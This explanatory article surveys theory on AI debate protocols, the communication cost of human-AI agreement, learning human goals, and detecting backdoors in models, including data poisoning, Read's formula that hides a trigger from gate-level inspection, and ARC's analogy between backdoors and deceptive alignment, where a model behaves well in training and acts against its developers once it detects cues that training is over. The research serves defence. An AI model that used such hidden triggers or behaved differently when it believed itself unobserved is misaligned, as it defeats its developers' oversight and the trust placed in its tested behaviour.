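In AI debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person with limited time or knowledge decides who is right. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit with a million gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to find the gate and three more to check its output against its two inputs. For any question that efficient debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. But this model assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake.

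*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which the debaters have limited computing power and people can judge the claim only after breaking it down. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater, Alice, names 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If her opponent, Bob, checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding an error is at least 17/66, or just over a quarter. If Alice names only 50 papers, a single error could overturn her argument, and Bob's chance of finding one may be just 1/50. The protocol therefore also lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

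The debaters then break down the chosen statement in the same way, and after d levels a person judges the statement that remains. If Bob's chance of success is at least 1/ρ at each level, his overall chance of exposing a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/1,024, so about 3,100 debates give him a 95 percent chance of exposing the claim. Checking every statement would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

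Li and colleagues also prove that about ρᵈ queries are necessary if debaters can use human judgement only as a black box, which answers questions but has no known structure. Using fewer queries would require some regularity in human judgement that the debaters can exploit.

### The cost of agreement

Even agents with unlimited computing power have to exchange information before they agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers N agents, both people and AI systems, and M objectives, each of which scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores on every objective differ by at most ε.

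In the worst case, any protocol needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

For ε = 1/1,024, this expression is 450 with 5 objectives and 3 agents, and 450 million with 500 objectives and 300 agents. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set. But the bound grows only linearly with the number of objectives, so it becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous.

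The number of possible states, D, can matter more. Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that if two agents start with the same prior, the number of messages they need doesn't depend on D. Without a common prior, Nayebi's protocol may need a number of messages proportional to D. If it takes 100 bits to describe a state, D is about 10³⁰. Nayebi's proof that this dependence is unavoidable covers only a restricted class of protocols.

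For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's time bound grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose requirements, his bound on the number of steps has more than 10¹³ digits. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so another might be much faster.

Nayebi's lower bounds concern communication, so they would hold even if P equalled NP, and faster computation would not weaken them. Kosoy's result is about computation, because her Student needs only one bit and could find it unaided with unlimited computing time. If the Teacher were allowed to state that bit, the Student could learn it without breaking any encryption.

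### Are human goals easy to learn?

None of these theorems shows that human goals are hard to learn. People's goals may belong to a class that is easy to learn, as conjunctions are, and people don't usually encrypt the reasons for their actions. Efficient IRL is also possible in some standard settings, as Zhao, Wang and Bai show in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*

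However, the reply also has to claim that an efficient observer can infer people's goals from their surroundings and behaviour. An easy class of goals isn't enough, because Kosoy's class has only two members, and the difficulty comes from an environment that hides the reasons for the Teacher's choices.

Children learn what other people want from a modest amount of experience, but they also ask questions, hear explanations and share much of their psychology with the people they learn from. Their success shows that human goals can be learned with these advantages, which an AI may lack.

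Researchers could get more direct evidence by training a model on people's judgements and testing whether it predicts new ones about as well as people agree with their own earlier answers. The test should include unfamiliar situations and cases that an AI selects because the model rates them highly, since an AI acting on a learned goal would seek out such cases. Good predictions on these cases would suggest that the relevant part of human judgement is easy to learn. Poor predictions would be harder to interpret, because inconsistent answers, missing information or a weak algorithm could cause them. If the same model succeeded once people explained their reasoning step by step, the computational difficulty of learning from judgements alone would be a more likely cause.

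High average accuracy might still not be enough. People often want things such as money only as a means to something else, and a learner may mistake the means for the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even slightly confusing the two leads to severe misalignment.

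## Does learnability help to detect hidden behaviour in a model?

A model can pass every test its developers run and still behave badly on a few untested inputs. Sometimes an attacker has caused this by adding a backdoor, a change to the model that alters its answers on certain inputs, called triggers, and on almost no others. For example, a bank's model might approve any loan application that contains a particular odd phrase.

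Searching a model for an unknown trigger is very hard in the worst case. In image models, the trigger is often a small patch of pixels that forces the same answer whatever the rest of the image shows. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether such a patch exists is complete for a complexity class above NP, so it would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender sees one input while the model is running and only has to decide whether that input is a trigger.

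### The defence game

The game has an attacker, a defender and a known class of rules.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original rule f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered rule f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from the distribution.
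4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender gets a full description of the rule and as many random examples of the rule's outputs as it has time for. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

The trigger must be drawn after the attacker has committed to f. Suppose instead that the attacker knew the trigger from the start, and that each rule in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could then choose the rule for the trigger as f and the rule for some other random input as f\*. Whether it received f or f\*, the defender would see a rule for one random input, together with a different random input, and could only guess.

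### Copies and votes

The defender doesn't have f, but it can try to learn f by training a fresh copy on random inputs labelled by the rule it received. If f and f\* agree on all of these inputs, the labels are exactly those that f would have given. Because the trigger was chosen at random, the copy predicts f's answer on it as accurately as on any other random input. The defender compares the copy's answer on the given input with that of the received rule, and raises the alarm if they differ.

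If the model's answers are altered on one input in a million, a training sample of 10,000 inputs has only about a 1 percent chance of containing an altered answer. If they are altered on one input in a thousand, the chance that the sample contains none is about 1 in 22,000, and the copy may learn the alteration too.

The copy also has to predict well from these examples. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a method whose error after m − 1 examples is at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the class. For d = 100 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 1 percent. If the disagreement rate is one in a million, a single copy is therefore wrong on an ordinary input at most 1 percent of the time and on a trigger at most 2 percent of the time.

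Voting allows the defender to use larger samples. With 200,000 examples the prediction error falls to 0.05 percent, but about 18 percent of samples may now contain an altered answer. The defender trains 2,000 copies on separate samples and follows the majority, which makes it very unlikely that the spoiled samples decide the vote. (Voting helps less with a trigger whose label is hard to predict, because many copies may make the same mistake there.)

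At a rate of one in a thousand, the defender would have to limit each sample to about 200 examples to keep most samples clean. That is too few for d = 100, because the bound on the prediction error is then about 50 percent. The defender's chance of winning therefore depends on the product of d and ε. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. For d = 100, the bounds are as follows.

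| Disagreement rate ε | The defender can guarantee at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% (guessing) | 50.5% |

The last column is derived from an attack in which the attacker picks d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and flips only the trigger's label. Every labelling is then equally plausible, so the altered rule looks just like an original one. Reliable defence is possible only if ε is far below 1/d.

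### Efficient learning gives efficient defence

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's method takes exponential time, but the defender can instead train the copies with any PAC learner. If the learner's error and confidence parameters are both 1/1,200, 922 copies are enough for a 99 percent chance of winning. So any efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided the disagreement rate is below some inverse polynomial. Such classes include conjunctions, parity functions and single halfspaces.

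The proof does not extend this list to DFAs, even though the defender can answer all of L\*'s membership queries by running the model. The proof relies on the altered inputs being rare in the training data, but L\* chooses its own inputs. An attacker can change the answers on strings that never occur under the distribution without raising ε. L\* might also learn f\* exactly, including the trigger, in which case the copy would agree with the altered rule.

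Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm for decision trees avoids this problem when inputs are uniformly random. It queries pairs of related inputs, but each input on its own is uniformly random, so the algorithm rarely queries an input whose answer has been altered. Christiano and colleagues note that small decision trees are therefore efficiently defendable under uniform inputs.

Some classes are easy to defend although they are hard to learn. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions that label n-bit inputs by independent coin flips. No efficient learner can predict them, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an alteration that is rare enough, and the defender wins by never raising the alarm. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that some class built from pseudorandom functions, which have short descriptions, is also easy to defend but hard to learn.

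For polynomial-size circuits in general, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that an attacker can hide the change so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. It is an open question whether small formulas are defendable. Kearns and Valiant's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a defence needn't involve learning.

### Checking the depth of a leaf

For decision trees under uniform inputs, the defender can use a much faster method than training copies. The defender follows the input through the tree, counts the different bits tested on the way (the depth of the leaf), and flags the input if the count is too large.

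Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves, the disagreement rate is below one in 100 million, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 14 or more. A uniformly random input reaches any given leaf that deep with probability at most 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.006 percent. There are at most 100 such leaves, so the probability of a false alarm is less than 1 percent.

The check catches triggers because they almost always reach a deep leaf in the altered tree. The trigger reaches a leaf of depth a in the original tree and a leaf of depth b in the altered tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches these same two leaves. Such inputs only need the right values on at most a + b bits, so they make up at least a fraction 2^(−a−b) of all inputs. This fraction must be below one in 100 million, so a + b is at least 27. The trigger is a random input, so a is at most 13 with a probability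 of more than 99 percent. Then b is at least 14, and the defender rejects.

The check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it looks at how the model computes its answer.

Vardi's proof that small decision trees are hard to learn is compatible with this defence, because it shows only that every efficient learner fails on some input distribution, which needn't be the uniform one. Efficient learners already exist for certain other distributions with independent bits. Even if trees turned out to be hard to learn from uniform examples, the depth check would still work.

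However, the check doesn't work on Vardi's inputs, because their bits depend on each other. If 20 input bits are always equal, a path that tests all 20 ends at depth 20, yet half of the inputs may reach that leaf, so depth no longer indicates that an input is unusual.

### Backdoors that training has to learn

The attacker in the game can write any altered rule directly, but many real attackers can only poison the training data by adding examples with labels of their choice. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that training must then learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so the attack fails if that rule is too hard to learn. If training does learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it.

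Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one condition, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. In the other, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum modulo 1,024 was at least 512. The following results are for 10,000 poisoned triggers.

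| Attacker's secret | Accuracy of the backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| 16 random weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With random weights, the models classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without finding the rule. Sixteen weights are too few for real cryptographic security. The difficulty is the same one gradient descent has with parity functions.

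The argument doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness used in training. The defender also needs labelled triggers, which may be hard to find. In another experiment, a trigger had to contain up to ten secret strings, and an existing search tool supplied candidate triggers. This worked well for one or two strings, but most runs with ten strings failed to reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

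### Models that behave well only in training

Christiano and his co-authors worked on the game at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) with a different kind of hidden behaviour in mind, called deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act against its developers' wishes later, when cues suggest that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares this possibility with backdoors.

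| Defence game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Input distribution | Training data |
| Original rule | Model that behaves well everywhere |
| Altered rule | Model that behaves well only in training |
| Trigger | Input with cues that training is over |

Here the training process takes the attacker's place. ARC argues that the disagreement rate would probably be low enough for defence. The VC dimension d of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, and ARC assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to that number. If the two models disagreed on much more than a fraction 1/d of inputs, the bad behaviour would show up often in training, and training would correct it.

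The analogy's weak point is the random trigger. In the game, a fresh copy probably gives the original answer on the trigger because nothing distinguishes the trigger from other inputs. A deceptive model would instead act on cues it had recognised as signs that training was over. Such recognition is realistic, as Christiano describes current AI systems in *returning to arc* (2026) as "already fully aware that they are being evaluated". Fresh copies might also become deceptive, since they come from the same kind of training as the first model. They could then all give the same answer on the trigger, and the vote would miss it.

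For some tasks, a defence can work even if the trigger isn't random. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses regularities in the correct labels to remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct label is a parity function of the input x. The defender picks a random string r, flips the bits of x wherever r has a 1, and runs the model on the result and on r. If both outputs are correct, their sum modulo 2 is the correct label for x. Each of the two inputs is uniformly random on its own, so if the model is wrong on one input in a million, the method fails with probability at most two in a million, even if the attacker chose x. But nobody knows of a comparable regularity in good behaviour.

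ARC suggests using information from training. In the negative result for circuits, the attacker relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily recognise the trigger. The developers of an AI system can observe the whole training process, which might help them in a similar way. ARC proposes studying games in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, or in which the attacker has limited computing time. Another variant lets the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. No one has yet shown that any of these changes makes efficient defence possible.

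Mechanistic defences may also carry over better than retraining, because whatever part of a model recognises that training is over should be active on the trigger and inactive on most training inputs. But an alteration needn't leave such an obvious trace. Thomas Read found an example with formulas, which for four bits is

(((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

This formula differs from "x₄ AND x₃" only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of bits, and at every gate, each combination of input values still occurs on at least one in eight random inputs to the formula. A defender who looked for unusual activity at single gates would find nothing, even with 100 bits, where the trigger is one input in 2¹⁰⁰. Rewriting the formula as "(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃)", or the longer equivalent for more bits, exposes the trigger, so a defence might have to simplify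 a model before inspecting it.

ARC is now looking for methods to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and predict when that behaviour will change. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a first success on simple, untrained networks with random weights. ARC's most ambitious goals include explaining trained models, and Christiano gives it about a 10 percent chance of achieving those goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.
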